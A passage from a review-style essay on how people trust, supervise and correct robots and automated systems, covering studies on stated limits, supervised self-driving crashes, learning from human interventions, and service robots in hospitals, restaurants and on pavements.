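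Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. The share was 63% with the explanation and 73% without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about three.

The explanation did change whom people blamed. Without it, half of them thought the user had made a mistake, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% blamed someone else. Of the people who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who suspected that someone else had changed the time. The explanation might therefore help people doubt the robot by reminding them that its information could have come from anyone in the household. But participants gave their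 reasons after choosing a time, so some could have been justifying their choice.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust, but that is hard to establish because nobody knew which time was right. A partner might have changed the schedule after a call from the doctor, so the robot could have been right and the user's memory out of date. More troublingly, 16 of the 35 people who blamed a fault in the robot still took the medicine when it told them to.

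The explanation was also not quite a stated limit. It gave the source of the time, but not the fact that the robot couldn't verify it or what people should do about the disagreement. A better test would be "Anyone in the family can change this, so check the label," which includes both a limit and something to do.

### Acting in time

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested Volvo Cars employees who supervised a self-driving car on a test track. The drivers had received specific warnings and were watching the road, but still had to act within seconds. Sixteen had read a two-page manual explaining the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. Another 60 had half an hour of training, which most took between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training listed objects on the road among the things the car couldn't detect, and a video explained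 that the driver would have to brake or steer around them.

The car then followed another vehicle for half an hour without error, except that it drifted out of its lane once for the 16 drivers who had read the manual. It gave reminders to anyone who looked away for too long. At the end, the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle, either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable car, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but didn't have to.

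*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a second analysis of these drives, helps to explain why. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The researchers also grouped drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, and timed their reactions from video.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle | Low trust | High trust |
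|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Started to steer | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

Both groups noticed at about the same time that something was happening, but drivers with high trust waited 0.8 seconds longer to steer. At roughly 20 metres a second, the car travelled another 16 metres in that time. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and about half of them never steered at all. These drivers had seen the obstacle and been told that the car couldn't detect such things, but they were waiting for it to respond.

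Several of them said they trusted the car because it had driven well until then. Victor and colleagues suggest that this experience may override what people learn in training. Half an hour of steady driving in a lane is poor evidence that a car will avoid a rubbish bag, but it could make a warning from the previous week seem less important.

People rated their trust after the event, so hitting the obstacle may have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only an association between trust and late reactions. They note that Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) also found more collisions among drivers with high trust. By contrast, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' understanding of cruise control influenced their reaction when it failed, but their trust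 in it did not. These results may be compatible, because the Volvo drivers rated their trust in the car to handle one particular obstacle, and that rating is close to a measure of whether they understood what the car could do.

The Volvo experiments can't establish that telling drivers about limits doesn't work, though people often cite them as evidence of this, because they had no uninformed group whose car also failed to brake. An earlier group of 30 drivers received only brief instructions, but their car stopped by itself, so nobody knows how many would have crashed if it hadn't. If 60% would have crashed, the warnings were very effective.

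The comparison between the manual and the training is also uncertain. The crash rate was 31% with the manual and 27% with the training, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 30-point reduction with training to a 20-point increase. If training cut crashes from 40% to 27%, an experiment would need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, far more than took part.

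Some drivers may also have had little reason to swerve. A few said that hitting the target in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous, and two of the five who crashed after reading the manual chose not to intervene. Under the rule that weighs the downsides of stepping in against the harm from a failure, running over a bag of rubbish could be a sensible choice. That explanation is less convincing for a car-shaped object, which drivers with the training hit just as often as the bag.

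The experiments support the more limited conclusion that a manufacturer can't make a dangerous limit safe by explaining it well and relying on the supervisor to intervene. Even with specific, recent training and reminders to watch the road, about a quarter of drivers were unable or unwilling to act in time.

### Explanations that increase reliance

Explaining a system's faults can make people rely on it more. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they weren't warranted.

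More reliance could be a good result if people knew when to rely on the aid. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of clear photographs and 50% of shadowy ones, and that two-thirds of the photographs are clear. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds would score 80% by always following the aid. If she learns that shadows confuse it, she can follow it on the clear photographs and use her own judgment on the others, raising her score to 88%. She might rely on the aid more than before, because a mistake on a shadowy photograph would no longer give her reason to doubt it on clear ones.

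Someone who is told why an aid makes mistakes may treat the explanation as an excuse. If shadows cause the errors, she may decide that those errors don't count against the aid and follow it on shadowy photographs too. An experimenter couldn't tell from average trust or reliance whether she had reacted this way or had learned when to rely on the aid. The experimenter would have to check whether reliance rose on the clear photographs and fell on the shadowy ones.

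An explanation might also work just because people like being given a reason. Nayyar and colleagues tested this in their simulated evacuation by varying how much content the messages had. The robot first led people on a needless loop around office cubicles. When the emergency began, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. About 60 people received each message, and the no-message comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

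| What the robot displayed | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Twice as many people followed the robot with the message "Because I am a robot" as followed the one with no message, even though the message told them nothing they couldn't already see. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that an empty explanation can influence people. The increases for the last two messages in the table, compared with no message, were significant.

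The message about the closest exit should concern designers more. It was relevant and easy to understand, but useless because both exits were equally far away. In a second experiment, a much longer message about the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than the short one and delayed their escape by about seven seconds. People had no time to check either claim. They are therefore more likely to act on a specific statement about a robot, whether or not it is true.

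### Signals during the task

If a robot states a limit at the moment it matters, people don't have to remember it. Desai and colleagues also studied displays of the robot's confidence in their experiment on driving a robot through a slalom course. The displays changed how people divided the driving between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted it. Similarly, when the restaurant robot explained its limits at the start, people spoke to it differently although their trust hardly changed. A researcher who measured only trust would have missed both changes.

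Displaying a robot's status can improve trust, but it also gives the operator more work, according to a report on the wider project published on the grants database Grantome. The project also found that people trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it, so higher trust is a poor sign that a display is working.

A robot's confidence display can help people choose when to take over only if the displayed confidence drops more often before a failure than before a success.

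A robot can't warn people about an obstacle it can't detect. The Volvo car didn't warn its drivers about the rubbish bag. Its reminders responded to the driver's eyes and hands, which it could monitor, and they improved how people watched the road. The maker has to tell people in advance about obstacles the robot can't sense, but the effect of such warnings fades if the problem is rare.

A robot may still be able to recognise places where such failures happen. A delivery robot that can't detect glass could carry a map of the building's glass doors, slow down near them and ask someone to watch. It would often ask when nothing was wrong, but the person wouldn't have to remember a leaflet's warning or work out whether it applied. This is a design suggestion, and controlled tests of it with mobile robots are hard to find.

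### Which statements are most likely to help

The table compares the main experiments by what people were told and whether there was a group that wasn't told.

| Experiment | What people were told | Group that wasn't told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beggiato and Krems | Specific limits, before driving | Yes | Informed drivers prepared for problems they hadn't yet met |
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | Specific limits, before driving | Yes, but not chosen at random | Informed drivers took over faster |
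| Victor and colleagues | Limits and the duty to intervene, before driving | No | 21 of 76 crashed |
| Holbrook and colleagues | That the robot was fallible, before the task | No | Most answers changed when the robot disagreed |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Why the aid might err | Yes | People relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have |

The two experiments most often used to argue that disclosure fails had no uninformed group, so they show how much over-reliance remains after a warning. The first two experiments show how much a warning can improve reliance. A warning could help most people and still leave a quarter of them in danger.

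The best-supported conclusion is that telling people a robot's specific limits works better than giving them a general warning. A driver who knows that her car may not respond to a motorcycle can prepare when she sees one, while a warning that the car is "fallible" doesn't tell her when to prepare. This conclusion comes mostly from comparing experiments that used different tasks and participants. The Pong study did compare specific examples with a general success rate for the same player, and its results tended in the same direction, but it had only about a dozen people in each group.

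It is less clear whether people should be told about a limit before or during the task. Advance warnings helped drivers the first time they met a problem, before they could learn from experience. People should be less likely to forget signals given during the task, and these signals, unlike advance warnings, can include information about the particular run. But these advantages are mainly theoretical, because no experiment here gave one group the information beforehand and another group the same information at the moment of decision.

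There is even less evidence that telling people what to do about a limit helps. The Volvo training did this, and 16 of the 60 people who took it crashed. But the evacuation robot's most persuasive message was about the exact choice people faced at that moment. That message increased reliance because it claimed an ability. At the same moment, a robot could instead say, "I can't tell whether this exit is clear, so check the signs." If that influenced people as much as the claim about the closest exit did, it would do far more good than a general admission that the robot makes mistakes. This would be easy to test in the same simulated building if the robot's exit were sometimes safe and sometimes blocked, so that researchers could count both the people who wrongly ignored the robot and those who wrongly followed it.

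## How beliefs about competence change the corrections a robot receives

If a delivery robot learns from interventions, a nurse who pulls it away from the wrong door corrects that delivery and also changes what the robot does on later ones. Leaving it alone may change its later behavior too. People step in earlier or later depending on what they think the robot can do, but the usual learning methods assume that they step in whenever the robot is about to go wrong, and only then. Two supervisors with different beliefs about its abilities could therefore teach the same robot different things.

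### Learning from interventions

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record an expert doing the task and train the robot to copy the expert's actions. Suppose engineers record a nurse driving the cabinet to the lift 50 times, always down the middle of the corridor. When the robot drives itself, a small steering error takes it closer to the wall than she ever went. It has no examples from there, so it steers badly and moves even further from the positions in its training examples. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, note that such errors compound and often end in catastrophic failure.

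DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method from 2011 that collects examples from the situations the robot gets itself into. The robot attempts the task, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and engineers add these examples to the old ones and retrain it. In a version called human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the training step, in which the software adjusts the robot's policy π to minimise

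Σ ‖π(s) − a‖².

Here s is a situation, a is what the person did in it, and π(s) is what the robot would do. The sum covers every recorded example. If the nurse takes over near the wall and steers back to the middle, the robot gains examples of recovering from an error, which the 50 tidy drives didn't contain.

People can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of an arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot uses each push to update its estimate of what the person prefers, and it should also track how uncertain that estimate is. If the pushes haven't shown whether the person minds the cup passing over the table, the robot can avoid the table.

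### Why silence counts as approval

Some methods also learn from when nobody intervenes. They treat the robot's behaviour as acceptable until someone steps in, and as unacceptable around that time. This is attractive because a nurse might correct the cabinet twice a day but leave it alone for several kilometres of corridor.

The method goes wrong if she steps in late. Suppose the cabinet turns towards the wrong ward and she doesn't catch it for eight seconds. The software may then store most of those eight seconds as examples of good driving.

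It also goes wrong if she misses the failure completely. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, m the share of those failures that the supervisor misses, and u the share of successful runs that she corrects needlessly. Among the runs she leaves alone, the share that fail is

pm/(pm + (1 − p)(1 − u)).

The cabinet fails on 25% of its lift rides. If a nurse watches closely, she might miss one failure in ten and help needlessly on 5% of the good rides. About 3% of the rides she leaves alone would then be failures. If she is busy with patients and misses six failures in ten, that share rises to 17%. A robot that treated every ride she left alone as a success would learn from many failed rides.

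### A strong robot and a weak one

In a Yale University experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested three assumptions that these methods make:

1. People correct a robot only when it is departing significantly from the goal of the task.
2. People can tell whether a correction is necessary.
3. People trade precision against physical effort when they correct.

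Sixty people each watched a robot arm try 64 times to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and move it whenever they liked. The researchers programmed a weak robot to succeed on 25% of its attempts if left alone and a strong one to succeed on 75%. In half of the planned failures, the robot went for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes.

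The robot also moved in one of three styles. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so an observer could guess the target early, and illegible motion first headed for holes the robot wasn't going to use. Ten people supervised each combination of competence and style.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn extra money when it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone got the full bonus. Because the plan was fixed, the researchers knew how each attempt would have ended without help, which is information a hospital's log of interventions can't provide.

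Wang and colleagues report that people corrected the strong robot earlier than the weak one, missed fewer of its failures, and made more needless corrections to it. They had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the strong robot and distrust the weak one.

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
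| Time before correcting, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time before correcting, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Path still to travel, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path still to travel, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

The figures in the first row conflict with others in the paper and may be reversed. The rest of the table is evidence against the first two assumptions. People corrected the strong robot on almost a tenth of the attempts that would have succeeded, and they often let the weak robot nearly finish before correcting it. The style of motion did not significantly affect how well people told failures from successes.

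Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a strong robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, while they give a weak robot the "benefit of the doubt" until it is clearly about to fail. This would fit the earlier finding that people with low expectations of a robot pet were less disappointed by it.

Effort could also explain the difference. People with the weak robot made about 47 corrections each, compared with 18 for the strong one, so they had more reason to save effort by waiting until they were sure. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the robot's competence changed both what people expected and how much work they had to do.

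The timing results are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although these came from 60 people. A few people probably made most of the needless corrections, since the average was 9.8% and the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. If the same people tended to grab the arm early, they could account for much of the difference in timing.

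The evidence for the third assumption is thin. Effort and precision were positively correlated, but the correlation was at most 0.18, so effort accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in precision. With the strong robot, no correlation was above 0.07. The paper also reports that, with the weak robot, the link was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion (p = 0.0075). If the 11 comparisons in the appendix count as one family, this difference is not significant under the paper's own method of adjusting for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.0045.

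### Figures that don't fit together

The Yale paper also reports a "false omission rate", the share of uncorrected attempts that were going to fail. This rate shows how often a robot would be wrong to treat silence as approval. It was 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one, and the paper advises researchers to be more wary of silence when the robot is highly competent.

Those rates don't follow from the paper's other results. Putting the published averages into the formula for silence gives a false omission rate of about 26% for the weak robot and 1% for the strong one. Averaging over participants can't explain the gap, because the average rate for people with the weak robot couldn't have been below about 8%, however unevenly the missed failures were spread among them.

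The number of corrections listed in the appendix offers another check. The weak robot made 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 were planned failures. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they made about 1,278 necessary corrections. The appendix lists 1,411 corrections, so the other 133 would have to be needless. That would be 28% of the weak robot's successes, but the paper reports 2%.

The figures fit together much better if the weak and strong robots' results for missed corrections and their false omission rates were swapped somewhere in the analysis.

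| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections listed in the appendix | 1,411 | 539 |
| Corrections implied by the published miss rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Corrections implied if the miss rates are swapped | 1,409 | 567 |
| False omission rate, as published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Rate implied by the published miss rates | 26% | 1% |
| Rate implied if the miss rates are swapped | 8% | 4% |

After the swap, the implied false omission rates are 8% and 4%, close to the published 7.1% and 4.1%, which are also swapped. The same conflict appears in the appendix, which repeats the analysis without the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts. With the first 32 removed, swapping brings the implied and published rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other. This is still an inference from arithmetic, and only the original data could confirm it.

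Swapping the figures for missed corrections would reverse the main finding about them. People would have missed 11.3% of the strong robot's failures and 2.8% of the weak robot's, as the researchers first predicted and as over-reliance would suggest. The finding about needless corrections would stand, because swapping those figures too makes the fit worse.

The explanation from expectations would then be harder to defend. If people were simply stricter with the strong robot, they would correct more of its successes but miss fewer of its failures. After a swap, they corrected more successes and also missed more failures. In signal detection terms, they were less sensitive, meaning worse at telling failures from successes, and not just readier to intervene. Perhaps their attention wandered because the strong robot needed them less often.

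The advice about silence doesn't hold for the session as a whole. The weak robot's uncorrected attempts were more likely to be failures than the strong robot's, whether the true figures are 26% and 1% or 8% and 4%. A weak robot fails so much more often that silence can be a less reliable sign of success even if its supervisor is more alert. On the swapped figures, though, the difference had gone by the second half of the session, when the rates were about 2% for the weak robot and 3% for the strong one.

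These participants had nothing else to do and expected to be paid for the robot's successes. A ward nurse will miss far more of a robot's mistakes, often because she isn't looking. A hospital robot could reasonably learn from a lack of correction only when it has some evidence that somebody was watching.

### What a robot can learn from the moment of a correction

Most learning methods use where a person moves the robot but ignore when she intervenes. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing helps identify what she wants. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people and cite the 2025 study as their source, although that study reports only 60 participants.

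Their method has two parts. One model learns how likely a person is to step in at each moment, given the robot's path and a possible goal. It uses seven features of the motion, such as whether the robot is heading straight for the goal and how efficient its path is. Another predicts where the person will let go of the arm from where she grasps it and the direction of her first movement, and so how likely each goal is. The software then scores each possible goal as

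(probability of the timing)^0.8 × (probability of the movement)^0.2

and divides by the total for all goals.

Suppose the robot cabinet has just passed the blood laboratory and is on its way to microbiology when a nurse takes hold of it. The chance that she would act at about this point is 40% if she wants the blood laboratory and 5% if she wants microbiology. Her first tug is ambiguous, with a 30% chance of occurring if she wants the blood laboratory and 60% if she wants microbiology. Based on the tug alone, there is a 33% chance that she wants the blood laboratory. Including the timing raises this to 80%, so the robot could turn round before she has finished pulling.

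In the tests, the timing and movement of a correction together identified the goal better than either did alone, as long as the person stepped in during the first 90% of the robot's path. When the researchers also included corrections from the last 10%, adding timing made the estimate worse than movement alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the right hole.

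The method could be wrong about what a supervisor wants if her opinion of the robot has changed. Its timing model uses the robot's path and the possible goals, but not the robot's record or what anyone has told the supervisor about it. Suppose the nurse now expects the cabinet to drive perfectly and grabs it at any wobble, so there is a 25% chance that she would act at this point even if she wants it to go to microbiology. Her timing is then weaker evidence of where she wants it to go, and the probability that she wants the blood laboratory should be 56%. A robot that still assumed a 5% chance of her acting would overestimate that probability.

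The features would also have to change for a mobile robot. Operators in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues often said they stepped in because of walls, narrow passages and dead ends, and none of the seven features describes the surroundings.

### Doubting a correction

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald describe an earlier approach in which a robot gives less weight to a correction that its current model of the task can't explain. This protects the robot from learning the wrong thing when a nurse bumps into it by accident. But it could also lead the robot to discount the corrections it most needs, if they concern something its model has never included.

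*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies a similar caution to spoken corrections, using agents that act in text-based simulations. When a user tells the agent that it has a fact or a procedure wrong, the agent treats the claim as a hypothesis until observations support or contradict it, or until it checks. If a visitor tells the cabinet that the lift is out of order, the cabinet can go and look. But checking works only for things the robot can perceive. If a nurse warns it about a glass door that its sensors can't detect, it will find no evidence that she is right.

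### How a failing robot affects its teacher

Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021), in *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, studied people who taught a robot by demonstration. When the robot was incompetent, people trusted both the robot and their own teaching less. Doubt about their own teaching matters for corrections because a supervisor should step in only if she thinks her help will work. A nurse who blames herself for the cabinet's mistakes might leave more of them uncorrected, even if she sees every one. This is an extrapolation, since the study concerns demonstrations rather than corrections.

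People may also misjudge whether the robot is learning. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots and found that people infer learning mainly from how the robot behaves. In some experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness led people to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing to help it.

People are likely to make the opposite mistake when a robot learns in batches. Suppose the cabinet retrains every night. A nurse corrects it at the lift in the morning, sees it make the same error in the afternoon, and decides that correcting it is pointless. If she stops, the robot gets no more examples from the place where it needs them. A notice that it updates overnight would prevent this and would be easy to add. The Yale participants showed no sign of giving up in this way, although their robot never improved. They missed fewer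 failures in the second half of the session than in the first.

A robot's brief acknowledgements can lead a teacher to think it has understood when it hasn't. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), people taught dance moves to a robot that said "alright", "ok" or "hmm" after each demonstration and asked to continue. Five participants said these responses made them believe the robot understood, until it began to make mistakes. Nine of the 11 who answered thought they had been good teachers.

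### Learners that show what they don't know

A robot could instead reveal what it hasn't learned by asking about it. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) tried this with a robot called Simon, which used gestures to ask a teacher about a demonstration. They argued that each question shows the teacher where the robot is uncertain, so she can choose more useful examples. Their pilot data suggested that the questions could make teaching more accurate and efficient but could also upset the balance of the interaction. In a follow-up, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared a robot that asked at every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that held back its questions further.

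A robot's questions can also mislead people about what it knows. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It asks by showing the person two movements at different heights, neither of which stacks the dishes correctly. She concludes that it doesn't know where the dishes go, and may waste time teaching it something it already knows.

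Displays have produced clearer results. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* includes an experiment in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair, correcting it by hand when it went wrong. The robot ran several copies of its learned policy and registered uncertainty wherever their outputs differed. Each person taught it with no display, with a computer screen, and with an augmented-reality headset and an inflatable wristband. The screen marked the points the arm would reach for, in green when the robot was confident and red when it was unsure. The headset showed the same points, and the wristband squeezed when the robot was unsure.

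With no display, people misidentified the robot's target chair leg 35% of the time, and so corrected the robot on a part of the task it wasn't attempting. This never happened with either display. The robot also placed the parts more accurately after lessons with a display. But both displays showed the robot's target as well as its confidence, and knowing the target would be enough to prevent the mix-ups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps to show people what a robot intends to do, but much weaker evidence that showing its uncertainty improves corrections.

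In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), the only information people received was the robot's uncertainty. Engineers trained an arm on cleaning tasks but left out the first or last part of each. Ten people guided the arm through the whole task, tried to identify the part it was unsure about, and then taught only that part. They did this faster, and raised the robot's confidence more, when a soft sleeve around the arm inflated as uncertainty increased than when the signal was a percentage on a screen or an inflatable pad on the table. Every trial included a signal, so the comparison shows that the signal's form matters but not how people would have taught without one.

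*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) came closest to isolating confidence. In the study, 87 people taught an on-screen learner to sort objects into bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. When a person picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted. In one version it moved more slowly when it was less confident, and in another it always moved at the same speed.

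Seeing the learner's guesses helped people teach it when it began with a mistaken preference for the closest bin. Also showing its confidence made no significant difference to how well they taught, but people who saw only the guesses tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the shape rule. Seventeen other people then taught a real robot that looked towards its chosen bin. Eight of them misunderstood the look, and almost nobody noticed that its speed varied, so a confidence cue that is easier to read might work better. Everyone first taught without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

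One version of the learner couldn't take shape into account, so it could never learn the rule for the outer objects. When people could see its guesses, they eventually realised this, but only after giving it more examples than they had given without feedback. The learner never stated this limit. If it had done so at the start, people might have given fewer examples.

A teacher also needs to know how the robot will handle situations she hasn't shown it. Sena and Howard (2019) found in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* that people taught better when feedback showed how well the learner generalised. Replaying people's own demonstrations helped them spot mistakes but wasn't enough to guide their teaching.

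### Stated limits and corrections in navigation

None of these experiments varied only what a robot said about its limits and then measured the corrections it received. Such direct tests are rare, especially for mobile robots. The Yale participants learned how competent their robot was by watching it. Someone who has only read that a robot succeeds 75% of the time might behave quite differently from someone who has seen it fail 16 times in 64.

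The available evidence supports opposite predictions about how a robot's stated limits affect corrections. If people are more lenient with robots they expect little from, a robot that admits its limits should get later corrections and fewer needless ones. But drivers in the AAA Foundation's simulator who had learned the limits of their cruise control took over sooner, and were also more ready to take over when the system was working adequately. Both predictions could be right if the effect depends on the kind of statement. "I often make mistakes" may lower a nurse's standards everywhere, whereas "I sometimes stop short of the lift" may make her stricter near the lift. To test this, researchers would have to show groups of people identical runs with different statements, train a robot on each group's corrections, and compare how well the robots drive.

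The most closely related navigation experiment showed people a robot's limits without stating them. In *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration* (2011), people taught a robot by driving it through a maze via a website. Some saw a detailed video feed, and others saw only what the robot could perceive. Those with the restricted view drove worse but were significantly better teachers, and their robots learned faster and performed more accurately.

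A likely reason is that people with the full video reacted to things the robot couldn't detect. When a nurse steers the cabinet round a closed glass door, she gives it an example of swerving in what its sensors register as an open corridor. It may learn to swerve in other open corridors, or treat her correction as noise. If she knew it couldn't detect glass, she could report the door to whoever maintains the robot's map, which would do more good than correcting its steering every day.

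## Service robots in hospitals, restaurants, streets and homes

Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, have heard what the robot is for, and usually have nothing else to do. In daily use, people encounter robots without a briefing, and a robot may run for weeks without incident. Someone in a distant office may be steering it, and its software may have changed overnight. Problems are also harder to report. A nurse has to know that a robotic cabinet can't detect a glass door and whom to tell about it, whereas a participant in an experiment can tell the researcher.

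Who can step in, and how, depends on the place.

| Place | Who can step in | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | Nurse or porter | Pushes the robot or calls whoever maintains it |
| Office building | Anyone passing | Presses a lift button or loads the robot when it asks |
| Restaurant | Customers and staff | Press a button, if the robot has one, or hold it back |
| Pavement | Pedestrians | Step aside or push the robot free |
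| Pavement | Remote operator | Drives the robot using its cameras |
| Home | Householder | Stops the robot or does the chore |
| Guided walk | Blind user | Stops walking or lets go |

### Asking whoever is nearby

The CoBots, mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press lift buttons for them and put things in their baskets, according to *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019). Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* calls this "symbiotic autonomy", in which robots take account of their perceptual, physical and reasoning limits and ask people for help.

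Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) described CoBot in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* after it had navigated for several hours. In *CoBots*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) reported that four of the robots had covered more than 1,000 km in multi-floor office buildings over three years. That averages about a third of a kilometre per robot per working day, so the robots may not have asked any one office worker for help very often. The distance is evidence that robots can keep relying on people's help over a long period, but it doesn't show how many people refused or how long the robots waited.

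Untrained people could handle the requests because anyone in an office can press a lift button. Passers-by also didn't have to estimate the chance of failure, since a robot without arms can't press the button. Conformal help requests differ because the robot asks when it can't determine which of several actions is right.

*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) studied a similar problem with ROBO-GUIDE, a robot that leads visitors through a building. It could recognise which floor it was on but couldn't call a lift, so it needed the visitor to press the buttons. Stating its limitations promoted help, but stating its intentions did not. A limitation might be "I can't press the button", and an intention "I'm going to the second floor".

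This is encouraging evidence for stating a robot's limits, and the robot and setting are similar to those in a hospital. But ROBO-GUIDE needed help at every lift, so help was never unnecessary. A cabinet that boards three lifts in four by itself needs help only when it would otherwise fail, and a statement that makes people more helpful in general could lead them to push it when it was about to board on its own.

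### A complaint button in a restaurant

A robot can ask for help only with problems it detects. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, tested a robot waiter whose main failures were mishearing orders and mistaking one item for another. The robot often couldn't detect these errors, so they gave customers a tablet with a single button that told it only that something had gone wrong. A language model then used the order and the list of actions so far to work out the likely mistake and make a new plan.

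The tests took place in a simulated restaurant, and several people took part in each task. One group of 91 people had no button, and a different group of 133 had one.

| | No button | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 38 | 50 |
| Completed without a press | 21 (55%) | 35 (70%) |
| Completed after a press | – | 8 (16%) |
| Failed | 17 (45%) | 7 (14%) |

Terashima and colleagues credit the button with raising the success rate from 55% to 86%. However, only eight of the 43 completed tasks would have failed without a press. The robot would have completed 70% of its tasks without the button, 15 points more than in the first test. Those 15 points could be due to chance or some other difference between the sessions, so the button's contribution is closer to 16 points than 31.

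Customers pressed the button eight times and eight tasks were recovered, so apparently nobody pressed it needlessly. This suggests that customers waited until they were sure the robot had failed. But 15 tasks would have failed without help, and customers missed seven of them, some because they didn't notice the failure. With so few failures, the true share missed could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%. Primary-school children were especially likely not to press the button when the robot failed, and they found it harder to tell what the robot would do next.

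The button also made people less anxious about the robot's behaviour. Average anxiety was 3.1 out of 5 without the button and 2.2 with it, although more than 90% of the people who had the button never pressed it. Only 36 people in each group answered the questionnaire. Terashima and colleagues suggest that having a way to correct the robot reassures people. But reassured customers might also watch the robot less closely, and this design relies on them to notice mistakes.

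In early 2026, staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had more trouble stopping a dancing humanoid robot that knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. In a video that TechSpot describes, an employee tries to hold the robot back while using her phone, apparently to find its controls. Two colleagues join in.

Accounts of the cause differ. An employee said someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). The company denied any malfunction and said the robot had been closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. In both accounts, somebody changed the robot's mode or position without foreseeing the result. A notice stating how much clear space the robot needs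 might have prevented someone from placing it so close to the table, and a stop button on its back would have limited the damage in either case.

### Pavements and remote operators

Most people who meet a delivery robot on a pavement haven't ordered anything from it. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. The robots had been operating there for more than a year, so the novelty had worn off.

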